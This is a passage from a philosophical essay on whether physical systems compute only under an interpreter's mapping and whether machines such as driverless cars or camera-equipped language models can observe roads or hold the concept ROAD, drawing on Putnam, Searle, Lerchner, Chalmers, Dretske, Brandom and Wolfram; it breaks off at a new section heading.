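Asking what a computer's states are about assumes that the computer computes. Some philosophers deny that it does so on its own. They hold that a chip's changing voltages count as computation only relative to someone who interprets them as symbols. On this view, "finding roads" describes how people interpret a network's voltages, and any meaning the voltages have comes from those people.

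### Pairing voltages with a program

Suppose a controller works the barrier on a mountain road. Its program has two states, OPEN and CLOSED, and one rule: go to CLOSED if it is snowing, and otherwise go to OPEN. The device itself has only voltages. To say that it runs the program, an engineer needs an implementation mapping, f, which pairs the device's physical states with the program's abstract ones. Lerchner starts from the standard definition. Physical law takes the device from state p to state p′, the program's rule leads from A to A′, and the device implements that step if

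f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

```
program:   A  ---- rule ---->  A′
           ↑                   ↑
           f                   f
           |                   |
device:    p  --- physics -->  p′
```

The two ways to get from p to A′ must give the same result. The engineer can interpret the voltage first and then apply the rule, or let the device run and then interpret the voltage. If the engineer reads 0 volts as OPEN and 5 volts as CLOSED, and snow begins to fall, both should give CLOSED.

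The definition doesn't say which f to use, and sometimes more than one works. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) gives the example of a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
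| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. The gate is physically the same either way. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a device computes always depends partly on the mapping someone has chosen.

There are 16 possible functions from two yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output, and relabelling the gate's wires can yield only 8 of them. Each of the three wires can be labelled in two ways, so there are 2³ = 8 labellings, and each yields a different function. None yields "one or the other but not both", because that function gives "yes" in two of the four cases and "no" in the other two, while the gate's output differs from the rest in just one case. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge in a note that the number of consistent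 readings falls as a system gets more complex, but they insist that the function still depends on the chosen labels.

The two readings can also describe the same policy. Suppose high voltages on the three wires correspond to snow, darkness and a lowered barrier. Someone who reads high as 1 will say the gate closes the road if it is snowing and dark. Someone who reads low as 1 will say the gate opens the road if it is clear or light.

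### Stones, walls and pixies

A more radical argument allows much stranger mappings. Hilary Putnam helped popularize functionalism in the 1960s, but in *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a finite number of states).

Suppose that over four hours one night the barrier controller goes through the states OPEN, CLOSED, CLOSED, OPEN. A stone beside the road cools during those hours, and its exact physical state is never the same twice. Call its states at the four hours s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, and let

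f(s₁) = OPEN, f(s₂) = CLOSED, f(s₃) = CLOSED, f(s₄) = OPEN

Each step of the stone now matches a step of the controller, so by the definition above, the stone has been running the controller's program all night. With a suitable choice of f, it has also been running any other four-step program.

Inputs and outputs restrict the mapping, since a stone doesn't lower a barrier when it snows and so can't implement a program that does. But Putnam thought they were the only restriction. Any system with the right outward behaviour would then implement every internal program that could have produced it, and he concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism. If he was right, a network that outlines roads correctly would count as running every program that outlines them correctly, and it would make no sense to ask which one it uses.

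Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, made a similar point in 1990. He wrote that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. He allowed that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought a deeper problem would remain. Physics deals with such things as mass and charge and has no place for symbols, so in his view a voltage is a symbol only because somebody treats it as one.

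Bishop used Putnam's result to argue against the idea that computers could be conscious, in his "Dancing with Pixies" argument (2002). If running a certain program is enough for consciousness, and a stone runs every program for a while, then the stone is conscious for a while, and so are clouds and rivers, as Bishop and Nasuto put it in their restatement. Bishop finds this absurd and rejects the assumption that running a program is enough. One could similarly argue that if running a road-finding program were enough for having the concept ROAD, every stone would have the concept.

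### What the stone would have done

The mapping for the stone covers only what happened that night. If it had still been snowing in the fourth hour, the controller would have stayed at CLOSED. The stone would have cooled a little differently, but nothing about it would have corresponded to the controller staying at CLOSED.

In the 1990s Chalmers used this difference to answer Putnam. He required the match to hold for everything the program could do. For every state A and every input, a device in a physical state that f maps to A would have to move, if it received that input, to a state that f maps to the program's next state. The stone has no tendency to do this. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) makes the same point more generally. One sequence of events fits many programs, but a mechanism's organised space of possible sequences fits far fewer.

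Chalmers found that this condition was still too weak for programs without inputs, because a device with little more than a clock and a dial could meet it. He therefore also required the program's states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the device. A controller with eight yes-or-no parts has 2⁸ = 256 states. Each state must lead to the right next state, and the parts must depend on one another as the program specifies. Such a device could exist without anyone deliberately building it, but an ordinary stone is very unlikely to be one.

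Bishop replied that experience can't depend on possibilities that never arise. If we knew exactly what inputs a conscious robot would receive for the next minute, an engineer could delete the parts of its program that those inputs would never activate. The robot would still go through the same sequence of states, yet on Chalmers's conditions it would no longer implement the same program. If its consciousness depended on the program, the deletion would alter its experience without altering anything that happens in the robot during that minute.

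That would be a strange result for experience, but not for concepts. Having a concept depends partly on what one would do in other situations. A driver who sees only motorways today still has the concept ROAD, partly because she would not have counted a runway as one. If a surgeon removed this ability, she would lose part of the concept, even if she never came across a runway again. So even if Bishop's reply works against conscious machines, it doesn't seem to support the idea that a stone could have the concept of a road just because someone can describe it with the right f.

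### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner's argument of March 2026 is closer to Searle's point about symbols than to Putnam's stone, so it would survive even if Chalmers's conditions ruled out every stone. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A physical system computes only if something maps its states onto a finite set of meaningful symbols.
2. Physics produces stable states but never a set of symbols.
3. So the mapping must come from an agent that already has experience and concepts.
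4. So experience comes before computation and can't be a product of it.

The second step depends on distinguishing two processes that engineers often treat as one. A transistor can settle at 5 volts and stay there despite small disturbances. Lerchner calls this discretisation and accepts that it is a physical fact. Alphabetisation is his term for assigning such stable states to a set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but it doesn't change the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. He argues that the physics doesn't make them the same symbol, so someone must have assigned them to it.

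He extends this to machines that don't seem to use symbols. Neural networks work with vectors, but the chip stores each number in a vector in a format with finitely many possible values, so he counts each number as a symbol. He argues that an analogue chip, in which charges vary smoothly, would still need an interpreter, just as the hands of a mechanical clock indicate three o'clock only because people have assigned times to angles.

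Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. With one key, a listener can read the series as a melody. Other keys give the same melody backwards, share prices or noise. Lerchner sees nothing in the voltages that favours one key over another.

He calls the agent in the third step the mapmaker. He avoids the word "observer" because it suggests someone who looks at a map that already exists, whereas the mapmaker forms concepts by picking out what its experiences have in common and then assigns physical tokens to them. The mapmaker is the whole living organism, so this doesn't require a little person inside the brain to read its signals. The organism's metabolism filters a continuous environment into separate states without anyone having to choose them.

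If all this is right, a larger program doesn't help. Lerchner contrasts the hope that consciousness will emerge from complex software with the way wetness emerges from water molecules, which depends on what the molecules physically do. A program, in his view, is a description of what a machine does, and adding detail to a description doesn't turn it into the thing described. A program with a trillion steps still needs a mapmaker for every symbol.

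Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a symbol has no effect on what a machine does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbol meant nothing. But he allows that an artificial system might be conscious, provided that its consciousness came from its physical make-up and not from the program it ran.

### What would follow for the concept of a road

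The paper's conclusion is about consciousness. It bears on the concept ROAD only through Lerchner's further view that a group of similar data points becomes a concept only if experience underlies it. Anyone who accepts that view and thinks computers have no experience can conclude that they have no concepts without arguing about what computation is. The forum post *Computation Enables Action Exploding the Simulation Fallacy* quotes Alex Bogdan's criticism that making consciousness part of what it means to have a concept "risks deciding the issue by definition".

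Suppose that only the first part of the argument succeeds, and nothing computes except under an interpretation. Computing alone then couldn't give a network the concept of a road, but its physical organisation, its training or its causal connections with roads still might. For example, the theory that a state represents roads if training kept it because it carried information about them doesn't involve 0s and 1s. Lerchner accepts that sensors can connect a robot's symbols with outside things, but he denies that this gives the robot any experienced meaning.

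The philosopher Ron Chrisley has pointed out that even if computation isn't enough for consciousness, it might be one necessary part of a larger set of conditions. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but that doesn't mean nobody can win in one, or that the car contributes nothing to the victory. Bishop and Nasuto answer that physical processes would then be fully responsible for consciousness, and that calling them computation would add only a description.

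This answer concedes a lot about concepts. The claim that a driving system has the concept ROAD requires something in the system that guides its driving, route planning and answers about roads. If physical processes in the chips do this, it hardly matters whether they are computation in themselves or only because we interpret them that way. Bishop and Nasuto would reply that the processes in a chip are of the wrong kind, but that is a different objection.

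### Changing the label and changing the voltage

Ma and Kanai offer the most detailed reply to Lerchner. They accept that people label a voltage "1" and decide what counts as high when they design a circuit. But once the circuit exists, the voltage either opens the next gate or doesn't, whatever anyone calls it. They argue that interpreting a system depends on an observer, but whether the system implements a computation does not.

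Ma and Kanai separate the two by comparing relabelling with intervention. Relabelling a state leaves everything the machine will do unchanged, while intervening means setting the state to a new value and letting the machine run on from there. If researchers had only renamed the taxi network's pattern for an intersection, the network would have kept giving the same directions. When they replaced the pattern with another one, the directions usually changed to match.

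Ma and Kanai propose two conditions for a computational property to belong to a system itself. The property must stay the same under any relabelling that preserves the system's behaviour, as a triangle's angles do when someone renames the axes. It must also depend on several variables that constrain one another in a way that interventions can reveal. The two-metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature whatever anyone calls it. This bending meets the first condition but not the second, because the strip has only one variable at that level of description.

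A network that settles into stored patterns meets both conditions. If someone disturbs one of its units slightly, the others correct the error, while a larger disturbance can tip the whole network into a different pattern. A lookup table, which lists an answer for every input, could give exactly the same outputs, but interfering with its internal states would reveal no such error correction. An experimenter can therefore distinguish between systems that give the same answers in different ways, a distinction that Putnam's result seemed to eliminate.

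Lerchner answers this kind of reply in his paper. He writes that as soon as anyone identifies a physical state as a network's "hidden state" or "readout", a mapmaker has already been at work. Ma and Kanai expect him to add that choosing which interventions to make is also a way of choosing an alphabet. They respond that a label can't be wrong about the system because it makes no prediction, whereas a researcher who divides a network into the wrong parts will predict effects that don't occur when she intervenes.

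Ma and Kanai concede that a researcher has to choose where the system ends, which quantities to treat as its variables and which interventions to consider. They claim only that, once she has made these choices, the system's behaviour determines how finely to distinguish its states. One proposal is to use the level of detail at which setting the present state gives the most information about the next one. Other proposals can select a different level in the same system, and the choice of proposal depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

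This seems acceptable. Anatomists also have to choose whether to study a heart as a pump or as a gland, and the heart pumps blood whichever they choose. But while the reply supports the view that a network has an organisation independent of its observers, it doesn't support the view that the organisation is about roads. The taxi network would respond to every intervention in the same way even if the same weights had come from the records of a board game.

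### Which voltages count as the same

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed an account of computation that does not require an interpreter. On his view, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to rules that depend on differences between the states, not on what the states are made of. The names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the mechanism determines which voltages count as the same digit by processing them in the same way. In Lerchner's example, this means 2.0 and 2.1 volts are the same digit if the rest of the circuit responds to them alike. An engineer could discover this about a circuit she hadn't designed.

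Lerchner answers that this hides the mapmaker without removing it. He grants that mechanisms have stable states, but says an outsider still has to decide how to group them into a particular alphabet. He tries to show this with a series of voltages that could equally be a melody or share prices. The example damages Piccinini's account less than it seems to, because whether the voltages stand for notes or prices is a question of meaning, which his account deliberately leaves out. A machine that plays the series backwards at the press of a button does the same thing to the voltages in either case.

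Oron Shagrir gives a harder example, which regroups the voltages instead of just renaming them. A device has two inputs and three voltage ranges (low, medium and high). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If an engineer groups low with medium as 0 and takes high as 1, the device computes AND. If she takes low as 0 and groups medium with high as 1, it computes OR. Both mappings work, and the device's behavior would still fit both under any intervention.

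The device does rule out the third grouping, which labels both low and high as 0 and medium as 1. Under that grouping, two low inputs give 0, but a low input and a high one give 1, even though both pairs of inputs are labelled 0, 0. So no function of the labels fits what the device does. It is a physical fact that only two of the three groupings work.

A defender of Piccinini can give two answers, neither of which requires an observer. The first is that the components connected to the device determine whether it works as an AND gate or an OR gate. If the next component switches only at high voltages, the circuit uses the device as an AND gate, and if that component also switches at medium voltages, the circuit uses the device as an OR gate. The second is that the device computes a function of three values, and that AND and OR are both true but less detailed descriptions of it.

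Shagrir instead concludes that a system can implement several functions at once, and that what its states represent helps determine which of them it computes. This is the semantic account of computation. In an example from Bishop that fits this account, a program that moves chess pieces could equally control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each lamp's colour depending on the piece assigned to it. On the semantic account, the program's states might represent bishops and pawns in the chess game, and something else or nothing in the installation.

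If Shagrir is right, Lerchner is right that meaning has to come before computation, at least in part. It would then be circular to explain a network's meanings simply by saying that it computes. But a system's states might represent something without an experiencing agent who assigns the meanings. They might get their content from what causes them, or from what evolution or training has selected them to do. Shagrir's account doesn't by itself explain where content comes from, so it supports the first step of Lerchner's argument but not the third.

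### Bishop and Nasuto's rejoinder

Bishop and Nasuto call the mechanistic account an important advance but deny that it removes the need for an interpreter. They argue that a good computational model has to match the causes at work in the mechanism, which limits the models a scientist may use. But a description that fits a mechanism well doesn't make the mechanism computational in itself.

Marcin Miłkowski, another defender of mechanistic accounts, has suggested that natural selection can take the place of the interpreter. An evolved mechanism has its function because it helped the organism's ancestors survive, so no engineer has to assign one. Bishop and Nasuto accept that evolution narrows the choice, but reply that it selects a mechanism for what it does, such as detecting food, and leaves open whether a given part computes AND or OR. That is probably true, but it matters little to whether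 the mechanism detects food, because an animal with such a gate in its nerve cells would find the same food under either description.

They also argue more generally that if two physically different machines perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical with either machine and must be a type to which both belong. Types are abstract, and a mapmaker has to decide which machines fall under the type. Bishop and Nasuto use this argument against Kanai too. They grant that voltages affect other voltages without an observer, but say that "the right causal organisation" is also a type.

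This argument seems to prove too much, because if belonging to a type made something depend on an interpreter, rivers and metabolism would depend on one too. Geographers have to decide which streams are large enough to count as rivers, but the water flowed before there were geographers. Metabolism, on which Bishop and Nasuto base their own theory of consciousness, is also a type, since a bacterium and an oak tree both have a metabolism although their chemistry differs in many ways.

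They would reply that they identify each conscious episode with a particular physical process, not consciousness in general with a type of process. But they also want to determine whether a new system has the relevant kind of process, and to do that they need to know what those processes have in common.

Bishop and Nasuto's remaining point doesn't rely on types. They argue that two systems could have the same causal organisation while only one maintains itself and has something at stake in what happens to it. They think the internal states of such a system matter to it in a way that no computer's states do. They don't think living tissue alone is enough. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by rat brain cells growing on a grid of electrodes, and Bishop and Nasuto report that it gave no sign of understanding or agency. They attribute this to the missing body and metabolism,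 though such a small culture of cells might have shown no understanding on any theory.

The claim that meaning requires a stake in one's own survival may be right, but it concerns what makes states matter to a system. It would be just as plausible if Piccinini had proved that computers compute without interpreters.

### The same step applied to a brain

A brain cell that fires only when two other cells fire together computes AND if firing means 1, and OR if silence means 1. Neuroscientists choose these labels, but nobody concludes from this that the person with that brain cell has no idea of a road. So the fact that people choose a state's label doesn't imply that the state is meaningless, only that any meaning it has doesn't come from the label.

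A sceptic can avoid the comparison by denying that brains compute. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, on the book *The Idealized Mind*, argues that computational models of the brain give us no evidence that nervous systems really compute. Lerchner similarly describes thought as the recombination of concepts that are physical states of the organism, not the processing of empty symbols. This position is consistent, but it implies that a brain's states have their meaning for some reason other than computation. The sceptic then has to show that no such reason could apply to the states of a chip.

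Lerchner points out that a logic gate switches because of a voltage, not because of what the voltage means. But a brain cell likewise fires because charged particles have crossed its membrane. He can reply that in a living subject the meaning is itself a physical state and therefore has physical effects. Someone who thinks that a network represents roads can say the same about the network's internal pattern for roads. To accept the first claim and reject the second, Lerchner again has to rely on the subject's having experience.

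Brains also settle into separate states. A nerve impulse either occurs or doesn't, and cells release their chemical signals in packets. Ma and Kanai observe that an objection to discrete states as such would therefore apply to brains as well as chips. They note that the parallel is limited, because Lerchner objects only to the assignment of symbols. By his own account, though, an organism sorts its surroundings into separate states without an outside interpreter, so sorting as such doesn't need one.

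Lerchner could say that people designed the chip's number format, while nobody designed the organism. That is true of the format, but nobody assigned the taxi network's patterns to intersections. The patterns developed in training, and researchers had to search for them afterwards. The forum reply to Lerchner puts the mapmaker inside the brain and argues that other software could do whatever processing the brain does. He would agree that an artificial system might do what the organism does, but he thinks that it would need the right physical dynamics and that running a program can't supply them. The two readings of the gate can't settle whether having the concept of a road requires those dynamics.

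## Observing and merely registering

A driverless car's camera responds to the road ahead whether or not anyone has assigned meanings to the voltages in the car's circuits. Someone could accept this, and also that the car's computer computes without anyone interpreting it, and still say that the car observes nothing. On this view, computers help people observe the physical world but are not observers themselves.

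Severini (2025), in *Computocene*, comes close to this position. He describes computers as "instruments for observing that very world", and when an imaginary reader objects that they may never understand it, he answers that he hasn't claimed they will. But he doesn't say that computers aren't observers. The argument for that stronger view, in general form, goes like this:

1. A machine with sensors registers physical states and transforms them by rules.
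2. To observe a road is to take something to be a road.
3. Registering and transforming states never amounts to taking something to be so.
4. So the machine doesn't observe roads. It only serves people who do.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and a machine can register a great deal. Sisini (2024), in *Analysis of how a consciousness-lacking mechanistic observer perceives real events*, describes a device made of two light detectors a fixed distance apart. It works out where a thing is from the difference between the positions at which the light falls on the two detectors. In the simplest arrangement,

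distance = f × d / shift

where d is the gap between the detectors and f is the distance from each opening to the light-sensitive surface, measured in pixels. If d is half a metre and f is 1,000 pixels, a point 20 metres away shifts by 25 pixels and a point 100 metres away by 5. The near and far parts of a real road therefore shift by different amounts. A flat wall that faces the detectors gives the same shift everywhere, however well someone has painted a road on it.

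So the device can register the difference between a road and a painted wall without having any concept of a road. Sisini adds that a viewer fitted over the detectors could fool the device completely by sending each detector the light that a real scene would have sent.

The premises don't fully support the last sentence of the argument. A guide dog serves its owner and also sees the kerb, so something can be useful to observers and still be an observer itself. The argument depends on the second and third premises. A few cases help show what "taking" might involve.

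### From a thermometer to blindsight

The liquid in a thermometer rises when the air gets warmer. Its reading can be wrong only by the standard of the people who drew the scale.

A dashcam records more about a road than any driver remembers, but it doesn't classify what it records, and it would record a runway in the same way. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) treats an observation device as an apparatus together with a scientist who interprets its output, and calls the output without that interpretation a "meaningless (!) pattern". In its example, a scientist who watches an encrypted video of a falling tree, and can't decode it, doesn't observe that the tree fell. This seems right about the dashcam too, but it shows only that something has to interpret the recording, not that a machine could never do so.

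A speed camera does more with what it registers. Suppose it measures a car covering 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, which is 60 km/h, on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. It reads the number plate and sends the owner a fine. The road authority, not the camera, is claiming that the car broke the limit. If the car was on the back of a lorry, the authority has to withdraw the fine, but the camera keeps working as it did before.

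A parrot that has learned to say "road" when it sees one produces the right word and presumably has visual experience, which few people would attribute to the camera. Yet it draws no conclusions from the word, and being told that it is really looking at a runway would make no difference to it. Experience and a reliable response are therefore not enough for having the concept ROAD, even if both turn out to be necessary.

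A driverless car uses its classification of the surface ahead to plan a path. If another sensor then detects a wall, the car may stop treating that surface as somewhere to drive. The car's behavior seems closer than the camera's or the parrot's to taking something to be a road and then changing one's mind.

Blindsight complicates the comparison. Some people with damage to the main visual area of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess, they can point to a light there much more often than by chance. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported on a man, TN, who was blind across his whole visual field by ordinary tests. He walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any, and was unaware that he had avoided anything.

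TN had the concept of a box, and his brain registered the boxes in his path, but he didn't take anything in the corridor to be a box. So someone can register a thing without observing it, even if they have the relevant concept. Some researchers suspect that people with blindsight have faint visual experiences that they hesitate to report, which would make the example less clear. Either way, TN's success in the corridor is a reason not to infer from a car's steering alone that the car takes anything to be a road.

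### Seeing a road and seeing that it is one

The second premise conflates seeing a road with seeing that it is a road, a distinction the philosopher Fred Dretske drew in 1969. Seeing a thing doesn't require knowing what it is, so a cat or a baby can see a road. A traveller who mistakes an ice road for open snow also sees the road, but she doesn't see that it is a road. She would have to recognise it as one by how it looks, which requires the concept of a road.

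The premise is therefore true only of seeing that something is a road, not of simply seeing a road. An enthusiast can't infer from the roads in a dashcam's footage that the dashcam has the concept ROAD. A sceptic who points out that a car has no visual experience gives a reason to deny that it sees things, but must still show that it can't recognise a road as a road.

Dretske noticed that people often see that something is so without seeing the thing itself. A driver sees from the gauge that the tank is nearly empty, though she can't see the petrol. One might compare a car's computer, which receives only distances and brightness values, with a driver reading a gauge. The sceptic will answer that the driver at least sees the gauge, whereas the computer doesn't see anything.

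In 1981 Dretske proposed that recognition goes beyond sensing by discarding detail, which he thought was the essential step from sensation to thought. A photograph of a road carries the information that there is a road, mixed in with information about its width, its colour, the weather and much else. The sentence "there is a road" carries the first piece of information without the rest. A network that turns a photograph into the answer "road" also discards nearly all the detail.

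Discarding detail can't be enough for observing, since the sensor that switches on a street lamp at dusk also discards detail. Dretske later required that an internal state help to control behaviour because of what it indicates, and he thought learning could produce such states. A thermostat fails this test because an engineer connected its metal strip to the heating. A network may pass if training gave one of its states control over the steering because that state indicated roads. If Dretske is right, the third premise is too strong, because registering can become a simple kind of taking when a system learns to use it in this way.

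### What makes a response an observation

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom hold that observing takes more than responding reliably. Sellars argued in 1956 that a remark such as "this is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker reliably says it when green things are present and knows that she is reliable. Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994), where he points out that things without concepts also respond reliably. Iron in effect sorts its surroundings into damp and dry by rusting only in the damp ones, but it has no concept of dampness. A parrot that says "red" when it sees red things is in much the same position.

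On Brandom's account, such a response becomes an observation through its place in inference. Someone who says "that's a road" commits herself to other claims, for instance that the strip is not a river and that vehicles could probably use it. Others can ask how she knows. If the strip turns out to be a runway, she should withdraw the remark and whatever she concluded from it. The parrot makes a similar sound but can't do any of this. Brandom therefore doesn't need a special inner act of taking to explain the difference.

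On this account, training changes what people can observe. A student looking at a cloud chamber, in which particles leave trails of vapour, may at first see a hooked trail and infer that a particular particle made it. With practice, she reports the particle directly. If a colleague doubts her, she can defend her report by citing the shape of the trail. A highway engineer may likewise see that a road is failing where a passenger sees only a dark patch.

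Brandom drops Sellars's demand that observers know they are reliable. He imagines an expert on ancient pottery who can tell Toltec from Aztec fragments by looking at them. She doesn't trust this ability and always checks with a microscope, but her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks they can credit her with knowledge before she checks, as long as she understands what it means for a fragment to be Toltec.

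The main objection to this approach concerns animals and small children. If observing that something is a road requires giving and asking for reasons, a dog that follows the same road home every day has never observed that it is a road. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. A defender can reply that the dog sees the road and has learned to follow it, which explains its behaviour well enough. But someone who accepts that reply shouldn't credit the dog with the concept ROAD while denying it to a car merely because the car can't give reasons.

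### A language model with a camera

Suppose a language model receives pictures from a camera and produces the sentence "There is a road ahead." Testers can easily check whether it does so reliably. They can also check its inferences by telling it that the strip is a runway. It should then withdraw "road" and any advice it gave about sending a lorry that way. A model that kept the advice would be closer to the parrot.

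Mancoridis and colleagues found that models up to early 2025 contradicted themselves, defining a concept and then misapplying it. A system that does this doesn't reliably grasp what follows from the concept, so the finding counts against those models on this part of the test. But people also contradict themselves, and Brandom's account doesn't require perfect consistency. Passing seems to be a matter of degree, and newer models may do better.

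Sellars's extra requirement can also be tested. The test is whether the model can identify conditions, such as fog or darkness, that make its reports less reliable, and whether its reports do get worse in those conditions. A general sentence about fog copied from its training text would be weak evidence that it meets the requirement.

Commitment is harder to assess. When a person wrongly says that a road is clear, others trust her less and may blame her, and she normally takes more care next time. A model can withdraw a claim within a conversation, but the correction may not carry over to the next one unless the model's operator stores it. If someone drives onto a flooded road on the model's advice, they will complain to the company, much as the authority is responsible for a fine issued using a speed camera.

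Brandom considers commitment a social status, so it depends partly on how others treat the speaker. But the speaker must also be able to keep track of its claims and respond to challenges. Otherwise, drivers could make the speed camera an observer by arguing with it. A language model with a camera seems to meet much more of Brandom's standard than any of the simpler machines, and it can fail in a different way from the parrot, which sees the road but can't reason about it. It remains unclear whether the model makes commitments of its own.

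### Sensors and nerves

Lerchner thinks that adding a camera does nothing to solve the main problem. He calls the opposite view the transduction fallacy, after the process by which a sensor converts one physical quantity into another. In a robot, light produces a voltage, which a converter turns into a whole number. A program, which handles only numbers, calculates further numbers from it, and motors turn the results into movement.

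Engineers might object that some recent robots use a single network to turn raw camera data into motor commands, without any human-readable symbols. Lerchner answers with his earlier point about the chip's number format. He also compares such a robot to a weather model connected to live instruments, which receives data about the atmosphere but doesn't become the atmosphere.

Bishop and Nasuto see this as a sharper version of Searle's answer to the robot reply. They also borrow a distinction from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, for whom a signal is a physical event that produces a definite response, while a symbol has a meaning. They conclude that a robot handles only signals. Lerchner uses "symbol" to mean a token that has no meaning for the robot, so his claim that a robot handles only symbols agrees with theirs.

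Receiving only signals does not by itself prevent a computer from observing a road, because people observe roads and they too receive only signals. When a driver looks at a road, light strikes cells at the back of her eye, and electrical impulses travel along nerve fibres to her brain. Wolfram's *Observer Theory* describes eyes and measuring instruments in the same terms, as systems that convert an outside influence into another physical form and then combine many small effects. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On Binding Objects to Symbols*, write that faked images reveal how weak the link is between physical reality and its abstract representation, in a computer or in a living thing.

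Lerchner answers that experience in an organism is "a given", which he attributes to the organism's metabolism and physical make-up. So the difference he relies on is in the organism's body, not its sensors. His point about sensors may show that a camera can't create experience, but to conclude that a car can't take something to be a road, he also needs the claim that doing so requires experience.

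The comparison with weather is similarly limited. A weather model would have to become the atmosphere to produce rain, but a person can observe a road without becoming one. The comparison is a useful objection to the idea that simulating experience produces it, but much less useful against the idea that a machine could observe something outside itself.

Lerchner also argues that if running a control program did produce experience, the chip would have to be capable of consciousness because of its material alone, whatever program it ran. This doesn't seem to follow. Different programs cause different patterns of voltage in the same chip, so someone who thinks consciousness depends on physical processes could still think the program matters.

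### Observers in physics

Physicists use "observer" in ways that make the third premise irrelevant. Today in Science History quotes Werner Heisenberg as saying that the observing system "may also be an inanimate apparatus, such as a photographic plate". The equations of quantum mechanics allow a particle to be in a combination of several states, but a measurement gives a single result. Physicists disagree about what causes the single result, and they often call whatever causes it "the observer".

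Most physicists who answered a survey by the journal Nature, reported in Gibney (2025), *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, don't think an observer has to be conscious. According to the blog post *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*, 9 per cent said an observer must be conscious. Another 56 per cent thought there had to be an observer but that interaction with a large-scale environment was enough, so a boulder could count as one, and 28 per cent thought no observer was needed. These figures are rough, because only 1,101 of the 15,582 physicists contacted replied, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 years of quantum mechanics physicists still can't agree on anything*.

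Other definitions ask for more than a boulder. Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, describe how the physicist Hugh Everett treated observers as automatic machines that store results in memory. *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?* (2011) likewise has an observer identify a system and record a value. Elshatlawy and colleagues' own "minimal observer" has a boundary and a set of internal states, and follows two rules:

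next state = f(current state, input)

action = g(state)

An observer's actions must also change its surroundings in a way that affects later inputs. A thermostat qualifies because, when the room is cold, f switches its state to ON and g turns on the heater, which warms the room. An electron doesn't qualify because it has no internal mechanism that updates in response to what it senses. A dashcam stores results, as Everett's machines do, but it doesn't meet the newer definition because nothing it does affects what it will record next.

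None of these definitions mentions concepts, but people use concepts when they state what an experiment found. Heisenberg (1958), in *Physics and Philosophy*, insisted that physicists must describe their experiments and results in the concepts of classical physics, the language of everyday objects and their positions. A photographic plate can register a particle without having those concepts, but a physicist needs them to report that it did.

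*What makes you an observer?* (2025) argues that if physical reality were nothing but structure, an observer could know nothing about the outside world, and that this counts against reducing the mind to computation. The argument resembles Newman's objection to Russell about structure. But a car with a camera, like a driver, is more than an abstract structure, and light from a particular road reaches both. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that only the driver can observe the road.

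### Wolfram's observer

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, writes that computation generates new states of a system, while observation ignores detail and treats many different states as equivalent. For example, a piston that measures the pressure of a gas responds to the combined push of a vast number of molecules, so countless arrangements of them would move it by the same amount.

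A program that detects roads in pictures reduces a huge number of possible images to "yes" or "no". Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2^100 forms, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Wolfram adds that this reduction can go too far. A program that outputs "yes" for every picture would have observed nothing useful. He also expects anything that deserves to be called a mind to have a good deal going on inside it, beyond what comes in from outside.

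By these standards, a thermometer groups states but has almost no inner activity, and a dashcam has very little of either grouping or inner activity. A driverless car has much more of both. Wolfram makes what he calls a "philosophical approximation" by counting a system as acting like an observer when it groups enough states together that it could supply a mind with a definite impression of the world. But he doesn't claim that every such system has a mind of its own. He thinks nobody can tell from outside whether there is an observer inside a system, and that we extrapolate from our own case, as we do with other people.

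A program that groups runways with roads may ignore just as much detail as one that separates them. Both are observing in Wolfram's sense, and both have registered the scene in the physicist's sense. But neither sense determines whether the first program has mistaken a runway for a road or correctly picked out grey strips. So a physicist who says that a detector observed a particle isn't contradicting a sceptic who says that a car has never observed a road.

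## Concepts and conscious experience

In 1690 the philosopher John Locke told a story about a blind man who had read all he could about colours and announced that he now understood "scarlet", which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. *Aligning sensations* quotes the passage, in which Locke concludes that nobody can get a simple idea like scarlet from words alone. Many people similarly doubt that a computer could know what a road is, because it has never experienced one.

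"Experience" can mean sensory contact, such as seeing a road or feeling it underfoot. It can also mean phenomenal consciousness, where there is something it is like to be in a state. TN, the man with blindsight, had sensory contact with the obstacles he avoided but reported no conscious experience of them. Chalmers's pure thinker is conscious but has never sensed anything.

People often treat having a body and having conscious experiences as a single requirement for understanding. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!* (2026) quotes an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems undergo no experiences, have no body and so "do not understand what they produce". A robot might one day give an AI system a body, but whether it had experiences would be a separate question, and the evidence on the two requirements is very different.

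### What people born blind know about appearance

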